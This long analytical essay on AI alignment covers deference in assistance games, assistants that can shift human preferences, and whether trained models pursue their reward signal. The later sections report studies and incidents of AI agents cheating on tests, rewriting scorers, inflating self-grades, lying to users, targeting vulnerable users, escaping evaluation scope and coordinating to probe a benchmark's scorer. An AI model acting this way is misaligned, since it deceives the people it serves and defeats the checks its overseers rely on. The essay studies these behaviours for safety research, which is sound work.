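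If the robot asks about every box, an owner with precious letters always refuses, because throwing out a box is worth −4 on average. An owner who wants the letters gone always agrees, because it is worth 6 on average, so the expected value is 3. If the robot throws out rubbish without asking and asks only about letters, the owner can infer that any box it asks about contains letters, and the expected value rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The best robot therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the owner is perfectly rational. If the owner told it in advance whether the letters were precious, it would not need to ask about any box, so better communication can also reduce deference.

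The robot does no harm in the attic as long as it is right about the boxes. But an owner watching from downstairs couldn't tell this robot from one that skips the question because it has misjudged what the owner wants.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the point on which Russell and Yudkowsky disagree by training assistants in games where the human's true goal is outside the set of goals the assistant considers. They would measure how the assistant's confidence changes as it watches the human. The result would support Russell if the assistant noticed that none of its candidate goals explained the human's corrections well and became more cautious, and Yudkowsky if it settled confidently on the nearest wrong goal and began to override people. The Minecraft experiments did not test this because the assistant had no off switch to disable.

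Researchers could also test the two-room problem by building an assistance game with a region where the assistant misreads human actions, then varying how much the assistant can learn about that region from outside. The theory predicts that the assistant will recover when it has a safe view of the region or enough independent ones. For the bridge problem, they could train a system on labels with known mistakes and then test it on cases where the label does not match the bridge.

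Such tests would be less informative about the agents that worry Cohen and Yudkowsky, because those agents would understand how people were testing them. The most useful result for those agents would be a theorem that limits how much harm a given error in the human model can do. The three-state example shows that no good limit holds in every environment, so the theorem would have to specify which environments are safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests hedging against failure here by testing ways to make systems accept correction without relying on uncertainty about reward.

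## Second dispute: is there a preference that the agent's actions leave fixed?

The argument about deference assumes that people's preferences exist before the robot arrives and stay the same afterwards. If the robot can change those preferences, its designers must also decide which version it should satisfy.

Suppose an assistant can spend a year helping its owner with gardening, helping with music, or supplying a drug that makes people want only the drug. The owner prefers gardening now but, left alone, will prefer music by the end of the year. A gardener values the three results at 6, 2 and 0, and a musician values them at 2, 6 and 0. Someone on the drug values the drug at 10 and everything else at 0.

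| Preferences that score the result | Gardening | Music | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's present preferences | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The owner's preferences when the result arrives | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| The preferences the owner would have had without interference | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Giving the drug scores highest only if the assistant judges the result by the preferences the owner has when the result arrives, because the drug then changes both the result and the preferences used to judge it.

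Using present preferences avoids this, but the assistant then spends the year on a garden that its owner will no longer care much about. It may even have a reason to stop the owner from discovering music, if a keen gardener would keep the garden in better shape. In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), anchoring AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences lowered the population's utility, though faster updating might offset some of the loss. The paper cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of past, present and future selves. But giving the owner's present and later preferences equal weight still favors the drug, which scores 5, while gardening and music each score 4.

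AI models can also rely on a user's outdated preferences without anyone intending it. The benchmark *HorizonBench* (2026) generates long series of conversations in which life events change a simulated user's preferences. All 25 leading models tested were less accurate about changed preferences than about unchanged ones. They also chose the outdated preference more often than evenly spread errors would explain.

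One approach, used in the counterfactual reward functions of Armstrong and colleagues, is to ask what the owner would have wanted without interference. This allows the owner's preferences to change naturally, but designers have to choose the baseline. If a neighbour would have given the owner the drug anyway, this method scores the drug at 10. The result also depends on when the baseline starts. If the owner is turning to music because of songs the assistant played last year, a baseline that starts today favours music, while one that starts before the assistant arrived favours gardening.

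### A preference that cannot move

This choice doesn't arise in CIRL because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made θ static. The drug can change what a person does, but not what counts as good for them. A robot that knows its owner's θ therefore gives the drug the same low score however eagerly the owner later asks for it.

Designers still have to account for those later requests in the game. If their model of the human ignores the drug's effects, the robot will take the requests as evidence that the owner liked the drug all along. If they instead include addiction in the world state and assign the drug a reward of 10 whenever the owner is addicted, θ is still formally static, but the robot now gains by causing the addiction.

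Changing what someone wants can also be part of helping them. The robots in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) plan to influence people's preferences, for example about which tray to put an object on. The researchers judge the result by a separate "true" θ that the robots can't change. This gives the influence a clear purpose, but someone has to know the true θ.

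### Preferences on a fixed schedule

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), preferences can change from round to round. The game has T rounds, N possible preferences and M_H possible human actions. In each round, the human sees the current preference θ and acts, and the assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preferences can follow any sequence, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins.

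The measure of success is *assistance regret*, the difference between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence. Getting close to that best pair is computationally hard, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues aim for 1 − 1/e of its reward, about 63 per cent. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

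Measured against the 63 per cent target, their algorithms' regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. In both cases the regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the pair can learn to work together even though the human's preferences keep changing.

This guarantee depends on nature committing to the sequence. Theorem B.2 concerns an *adaptive* nature, which chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. It states that there are assistance games with N ≥ 3 and 1 < M_H < N in which any learning algorithm must suffer a regret of at least

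(M_H − 1)/(2M_H + 2) · T.

Here the comparison is with the full reward of the best fixed pair, not 63 per cent of it.

With three preferences and two human actions, the bound is T/6. In the game used for the proof, the human's action is only a signal, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant names the current preference. Two signals aren't enough to distinguish three preferences, but with a fixed code that omits the rarest preference, the assistant names the correct one in at least two-thirds of the rounds.

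A pair that is still learning does worse. Suppose one signal makes the assistant name the first preference more than half the time, and the other does the same for the second. Then neither signal can make it name the third more than half the time. Nature can therefore always find a preference that the pair will convey with probability at most one-half. Over 600 rounds, the pair's expected earnings are at most 300, while the best fixed code would have earned at least 400. With five preferences and four signals, the same argument rules out even the 63 per cent target, because 63 per cent of four-fifths is slightly more than one-half.

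The theorem is about a hostile nature, so it doesn't show what happens when the assistant itself changes the human's preferences. Regret would be a misleading measure in that case, because the game scores each round by the human's preference in that round. This scoring is harmless as long as the assistant can't affect the sequence of preferences. If it could, it might make the human want the same thing in every round, supply that thing perfectly and have no regret.

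### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do model an assistant that changes the person. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped to introduce CIRL, are co-authors. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds θ to the things an action can change:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Here θ covers everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate an action, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can also assign rewards to the system's actions while the person has a different θ.

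In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn Bob into a believer, and he recovers if the system stops showing them. Bob normally values doing nothing at 10 per step and seeing the theories at −100, but as a believer he values seeing them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. No policy is best by both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. Over three steps, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, because that earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30.

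In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant motivates him, and if he becomes a poet he will dislike the life. The two examples expose faults in most of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
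| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards converting Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step if the system did nothing | Can't improve on the natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
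| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
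| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

Scoring the assistant by the person's initial preferences removes its direct incentive to change them, as current-reward-function optimization does. Carroll and colleagues point out that the assistant may still change those preferences as a side effect of satisfying them. The assistant should make Derek a poet and keep him one if it is scored by his initial preferences, even though he will then value his life at −10 per step.

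Designers can't remove these incentives just by changing how far ahead the system plans. Suppose getting someone addicted lowers the assistant's ratings by a total of 20, but then raises them from 6 a year to 10. A system that counts ratings as they arrive gains from this if it plans more than five years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of worlds with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough horizon gains by making the change. Planning only one step ahead leads a system to choose clickbait instead, which raises ratings at once but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further may avoid it.

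ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence only when it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the system's policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. This permits help that Bob would accept under every reward function he might come to have. But ordinary Bob prefers inaction to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so in his case only inaction passes. The rule also requires defining inaction, which is hard for a system like a social media feed that has to show its users something.

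A better formula might not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired user, Diana, to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudges, and energized Diana wants them, even for times when she is tired. The states, actions and numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and write it into the model.

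Data from real people can be just as ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants whose moral choices, over several sessions, came to depend on fewer features of the cases. This might be because they stopped considering all the information, in which case an AI should perhaps ignore the change, or because they formed clearer views, in which case it should follow them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model by Carroll and colleagues but consider ParetoUD too conservative. They regard influence as unavoidable and try to limit it. They split preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and let a system improve people's estimated well-being only within constraints. One constraint limits conflict between the layers, such as when someone works longer hours to support a family and ends up neglecting it. Another requires that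 a person looking back with their final preferences would not strongly prefer to have done something else.

That second constraint wouldn't exclude the drug, since someone who wants only the drug may be very glad to have taken it. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system can shift a person's preferences, which could exclude the drug. But to measure a shift, designers need to know how the person would have changed otherwise, so they again have to choose a baseline. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch and leave open how to measure most of its terms.

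### Is there one utility function to find?

Defenders of a static θ can reply that it could assign a value to a person's whole history, including how their wants change, rather than list only today's wants. The owner's θ might then give a high value to a gradual move to music and a low value to the drug, even though the owner would enjoy the drug. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a value for every complete history, they can always rewrite the problem with a single fixed reward function that gives that value at the end. The proof doesn't establish which values to choose, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one "true" reward function that designers could discover.

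Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Someone who eats cake may like cake and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do couldn't work out from that alone what the person wanted.

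Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior doesn't settle what they want. One of the simplest is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want, at every moment, to do exactly what they do. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse and consistently fails to get it.

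Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates someone when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. By this definition, supplying the drug is manipulation if the drug user still wants to garden and is failing to do it, but not if the user now wants the drug and is pursuing it well.

Their remedy is to add *normative assumptions* about how people's behaviour relates to their values. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. CIRL's human model contains such assumptions too. The result is therefore compatible with a static θ, but designers have to supply some of the assumptions needed to infer it. They also can't assume that people already have a definite preference on every question. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when its results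 were described as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical.

John Wentworth raises a different difficulty in the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern things in their own mental models, many of which they never observe. For example, people want strangers they will never meet or affect to be happy, and their behaviour reveals little about this. If an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds, and the person ranks worlds low only when mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn that people want genocides to stay out of the news rather than to not happen.

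Some values may also refer to things that don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that uses this person's model of the world will make false predictions, and one that uses a better model will find no ghosts. A reviewer of the essay replies that people don't have a fixed model of the world, because they learn. Their values could apply to a rough picture of the world, and each more detailed theory they might adopt would come with a translation back into that picture. An AI could then use the same values with a better theory, though some theories might fit the evidence equally well but imply different conclusions about what is valuable.

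This reply also suggests that some apparent changes in preference are only changes in belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may stop leaving food out for them without becoming less kind. If designers separated beliefs from values, θ would have less to explain, but they would still have to decide what counts as a belief and what counts as a value.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects to assigning a single utility function even to a person who never changes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, any utility function misrepresents what people value by ranking all outcomes on one scale, and the agent in an assistance game is trying to learn something that doesn't exist.

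The standard reply is to keep several utility functions and reject an option only if another is better on at least one value and worse on none. Spizzirri answers that the system must still choose among the options that remain. It can choose arbitrarily, ask a person every time, or weigh the values against each other, which Berlin thought had no correct solution.

I think this objection counts more against calling one choice optimal than against building a useful assistant. People also choose between liberty and safety without a common measure, and Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. A system could consider many ways of weighing a person's values and avoid actions that are bad under nearly all of them. That would rule out the drug for almost everyone, as long as the set didn't include the values the drug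 creates. It would give less guidance about whether to nudge Diana.

### Judgements before and after influence

Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, so a theorem alone can't decide which influence is acceptable. An experiment could test whether people's views on this are stable. Researchers could describe several kinds of influence to volunteers and ask which they would accept, then randomly assign the volunteers to assistants that use different kinds, or to no assistant. After some months, the researchers would repeat the questions.

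If the volunteers' answers stayed much the same whichever assistant they had used, designers would have a good candidate for a θ that the assistant's actions leave fixed. If each group came to approve of whatever its own assistant had done, approval after the fact would be useless as a test, and designers would have to rely on earlier judgements or a baseline. The result would be hardest to interpret if one group changed its mind for reasons the other groups also found convincing, because its members might have learned something nobody could have appreciated beforehand.

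Theorists could study the gap between the two results of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues by letting the assistant change the human's preferences a limited number of times. They would need to replace regret with a measure that the assistant can't improve by making the human easier to please.

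## Third dispute: do trained AI systems pursue the signal that scores them?

Most of the arguments so far concern an agent programmed to compare plans by an explicit objective. A language model is instead trained by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until its outputs score well, and the finished network need not represent the score. Whether such a system would tamper with its scorer depends on what it learned in training, which is largely an empirical question.

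### What reward does to a network

Dewey wrote in 2011 that reinforcement learners "by definition, act to maximize their expected observed rewards". The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes the words "by definition". In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward is a tool for shaping a network during training and that the network won't necessarily learn to seek it.

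REINFORCE, one of the algorithms the essay covers, shows why. The network gives each available action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If action a earns reward r in situation s, training changes the network's settings w by

Δw = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that would make the action more likely. α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, usually the recent average reward. An action becomes more likely if it earns more than the baseline and less likely if it earns less. The network doesn't use this formula to choose its actions, and it may never predict a reward.

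The parcel robot earns 10 by sorting and 900 by rewriting its module. If its untrained network would rewrite the module in one run out of a million, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it never does so in 1,000 training runs, in which case the 900 has no effect on what it learns. AIXI, by contrast, could predict the 900 without ever having rewritten the module. But if the network does rewrite the module during training, r − b is about 890, and it becomes much more likely to do so again.

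Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza might not be a reward optimizer, because it might have come to value pizza instead.

The essay is about *model-free* methods, which adjust a network's behaviour without building a model of the world to plan with. Turner accepts that a system pursues reward if most of its power comes from searching for plans that score highly on an explicit reward criterion, as AIXI's does. The results about AIXI-like agents therefore stand, and the dispute is about how closely trained networks resemble them. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this disagreement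 is verbal, because a training algorithm can optimize reward while the network it produces pursues something else.

### Feedback that cannot count against the mistake

Demski agrees with Turner that Dewey's "by definition" claim is wrong, but gives another reason to worry about wireheading, which is that training can correct a fault only if the fault reduces reward.

Suppose two equally competent robots have different aims: one tries to sort parcels, and the other tries to get high reports from the module. They score the same while the module is accurate. But if the module also reports 1 for an empty box, and an empty box is all the robot can find in 5 steps out of 100, the first robot scores 95 and the second scores 100. A system that correctly models the process that produces its feedback will always score at least as well as one that doesn't, so training on that feedback doesn't favor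 the first robot. Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their idealized agent.

Designers could let the robot tamper during training and punish it for doing so. Demski points out that this would not stop the robot from manipulating people, and that designers are more likely to notice such a gap if they first work out formally what they want to train. This argument also supports the theoretical designs, because they describe the kind of agent that training should produce.

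Turner replies that the timing of rewards matters. Suppose the robot comes to value sorted parcels before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns about the module, it already gets nearly as much reward as it can by sorting, so r − b is close to zero and training hardly changes the robot. A desire for high reports would then get almost no reinforcement.

Demski doubts this, though with low confidence. Some theoretical work on deep networks suggests that training changes their parameters so little that the effect of an example hardly depends on when it arrives, as if every hypothesis were present from the beginning. Demski thinks this may be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner answers that the argument proves too much, since an agent that cared about diamonds could discover its training process and set its own learning rate to zero, after which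 no reward could change it. The counterexample is fair, but such an agent has also made itself impossible to correct, like the TI-considering agent that avoids its user.

Turner also objects to describing training as a contest between hypotheses about where reward comes from. Turner thinks reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, whether or not they predict reward. This objection doesn't undermine Demski's argument, which relies only on the second robot earning at least as much reward as the first. But Demski's argument establishes less than Dewey claimed. It shows that reward can't rule out a system that pursues the signal, but not that training will produce one.

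Turner has since withdrawn one argument from 2022, that a network would have learned nothing about reward early in training and so couldn't start to seek it. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text describes clever AI systems as seeking reward, and the models may imitate them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

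### Desires that reward has edited

A system that plans ahead looks more like AIXI than a model-free network does. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a planner usually won't aim to maximize its reward signal. The essay describes the learner as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The agent finds out about rewards only when they arrive, so it has to judge imagined plans by its current desires. If it gives a plan 10 points and the plan brings a reward of −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable.

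In this picture, the learner's desires serve as its utility function, and reward is an outside force that occasionally changes them. The learner is therefore a rather messy observation-utility agent. It judges a plan to seize its reward button by its current desires, so it may or may not favor the plan.

Byrnes's main example is humans. Most people want to feel good, other things being equal, which resembles what the essay calls a *weak wireheading drive*. Very few have a *strong* one, which would mean caring about nothing else. The comparison is loose because, as Byrnes notes, feelings of pleasure may not correspond closely to the brain's reward signal.

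One reason the drive might stay weak is that the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit. A child learns that eating candy brings a certain reward, and learns years later that certain signals in the brain go with it. By then there is no error left for the demon to correct. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and a simple learning rule reproduces it. Let each concept in the agent's mind have a value, and after each reward change those values in proportion to

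reward − sum of the values.

If candy already has a value of 1 and the reward is also 1, the difference is zero, so the brain signal's value stays at zero. If the agent had known both concepts from the start and learned about them equally fast, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5.

The second case is closer to a language model, which knows the concept of reward before anyone rewards it. Blocking is therefore weaker evidence about language models than about people. Byrnes gives another reason that may apply better to language models. If most of the credit goes to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives slightly too late to receive it.

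Learned desires bring back the problem of correction. Byrnes would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if a process in the brain gradually ended a parent's love for their children. For the same reason, an agent that understands the demon will by default want to sabotage it. Byrnes suggests that designers might find the reward signal in the agent's model of the world and fix its desirability at neutral, but they would have to be able to read that model. Demski found Byrnes's account reasonable but called the situation a mess, because it is hard to give such an agent evidence that will eventually rule out wireheading. Demski would not rely on rewards alone for feedback.

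### Exploiting a flawed score

Researchers who experiment on language models often use "reward hacking" for three different things. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts lists, and a set of tests scores it. The model could write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers, which exploits a flaw in the score. It could rewrite the tests so that everything passes, which alters the scoring code. Or it could convince a human reviewer that a broken program works, which influences the judge. The first leaves the scoring process intact, so it is not wireheading.

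Exploiting tests is common, and agents learn it from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where the record was empty again: 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

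The most interesting result on motive comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". An agent that cared only about its score would have little reason to copy a method that had just failed. It seems more likely that many of these agents were following an example, although the label clearly made some difference. The experiments used models that were already trained, so they can't show which part of training produced this tendency to copy.

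The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by having them find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Every model tested cheated some of the time. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's own systems. These models were still looking for the flag, as instructed, so their behaviour is as consistent with excessive commitment to the task as with a desire for the score.

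AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and infers that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them. The newest results vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the share was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tracker's launch, gives 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

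These rates cover more than wireheading. According to Faisal, the benchmark counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That was bad work, but it didn't interfere with any scoring process. A low rate also doesn't establish a model's motive. If training had penalized cheating in similar situations, a model that sought high scores would have learned to behave well in them.

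### Altering the scorer

Users report tampering less often than other kinds of cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. These figures are rough because nobody has verified the complaints and users can report only what they notice.

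Early experiments also found little tampering. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues studied whether language models would progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that Denison's team saw tampering only in very rare cases, even with carefully crafted training curricula. Turner counts this result as support for the view that trained systems don't primarily seek reward.

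Later work has produced tampering much more readily, at least when models can easily edit the scorer. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let models edit the function that tested their code. During reinforcement learning, they learned to replace its checks with print statements, so that any program passed. The researchers gave the models this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and note that removing the access would usually be simpler. The models altered the scoring code, as the optimal learner did in the gridworld of rocks and diamonds. But a model could learn this trick without any general interest in reward, because REINFORCE would strengthen it as it would any other rewarded action.

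*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave models even more direct access to the scorer by letting them grade themselves. The researchers proved that a reward maximizer in this position should always give itself top grades if honest ones would earn less, however much it values future reward. They also trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

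The training had three versions. In the control version, an external check of the answer set the reward. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" version, that grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade version and 0.55 in the honest version, where inflating a grade earned nothing. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, selfgrade inflation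 was only about 0.20.

The REINFORCE formula can explain these results without reference to the models' goals. If the average reward is 0.5, an answer that the model grades at 1 has an advantage of 0.5 whether it is right or wrong. Training therefore reinforces the high grade but doesn't consistently favour accurate answers. The models also never had to choose between reward and the task, because they could always give a good answer and a top grade. Mistral did something like this in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right. The experiment confirms that a model will learn to raise a signal it controls, but it doesn't test whether the model is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

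The honest version suggests that cutting the connection between a model's evaluation and its reward could stop models of this size from inflating their grades. The researchers caution that a more capable model might still inflate its grades, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to explain as a simple trick. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the benchmark's scorer worked, as part of a larger effort to fool or tamper with it, rather than stealing the answers.

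This behaviour is much closer to the wireheading that theorists predicted than a print statement in a test function is. The agents treated the scorer as an object in the world, investigated it and planned around it over several days. However, METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. The scorer also belonged to a benchmark, so the agents' interest in it doesn't establish that they valued the reward from their training.

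### Influencing the judge

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when the score comes from the person using the system. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained the model on these ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

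| Situation | How users rated the model | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse | Well if it supported the temptation | To encourage the user |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Badly if it admitted the error | To lie, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful | Better after doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
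| A user asks a political question | Well if it agreed with them | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Similar training had similar effects on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

When the model encouraged a drug user or flattered someone's politics, it mostly exploited a weakness that was already in the ratings. The other two kinds of situation are better examples of the hard problem of wireheading, because in them the model influenced the judge. Lying about a booking changed what the judge believed, and persuading someone to try a harmful activity changed what the judge did and so how they rated the rest of the conversation.

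The researchers also tested what happens when only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognize them from clues about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Such targeting is hard to notice from the average rating. Suppose most users rate honest advice 0.9 on average, while the vulnerable 2 per cent rate it 0.5 and harmful encouragement 1. A model that is honest with everyone averages 0.892, and one that gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users averages 0.902. Training favours the second model, although its average rating is only 0.01 higher.

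Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem as well. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on those tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. MONA doesn't block hacks that take a single step, so it would not have prevented the harm in the drug and political conversations, where the model gave only one reply.

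When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good and rarely stated a harmful aim. The original training had not used written reasoning, so the model seems to have learned the behaviour first and then produced reasons to fit it. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes dispositions. It gives less support to Turner's belief that training on human feedback works well when done skilfully, because skilled trainers would have to notice ratings that go wrong for one user in fifty.

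All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe the set-up for advice about harmful activities as unrealistic. They also note that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, which makes it harder to exploit that rater's weaknesses. They tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The experiment is good evidence that training on flawed human judgement can teach a model to manipulate people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether models form long-range plans to change their judges.

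### Telling a habit from a goal

A model that rewrites its tests may be repeating something that worked in training, interpreting the task as passing the tests, or pursuing the score itself. Asking the model doesn't settle which explanation is right. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Turner adds that even a model that writes about getting a higher reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

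Changing the situation after training would be more informative, because the possible motives then lead to different behaviour.

| Change after training, which the model knows about | Habit | Goal is the task | Goal is the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old cheat no longer works | Cheats as before | Works honestly | Looks for another way to raise the score |
| An unfamiliar way to alter the scorer appears | Ignores it | Ignores it | Uses it |
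| Finishing the task no longer affects the score | Carries on as before | Finishes the task | Loses interest in the task |

Vaid's agents, which copied cheats that had been rejected, seem to fit the first column best. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem closer to the last column, at least in how they treated an unfamiliar scorer.

Turner has proposed a test for whether a system is a reward optimizer. The system would have to choose the reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and the tendency would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations. None of the experiments described here gave models a choice between the reward and completing the task. Researchers could check that such a test works by including a model they had deliberately made into a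 reward-seeker. Turner suggests one way to make such a model: tell a model to maximize its reward while it generates training examples, then remove that instruction before training on them.

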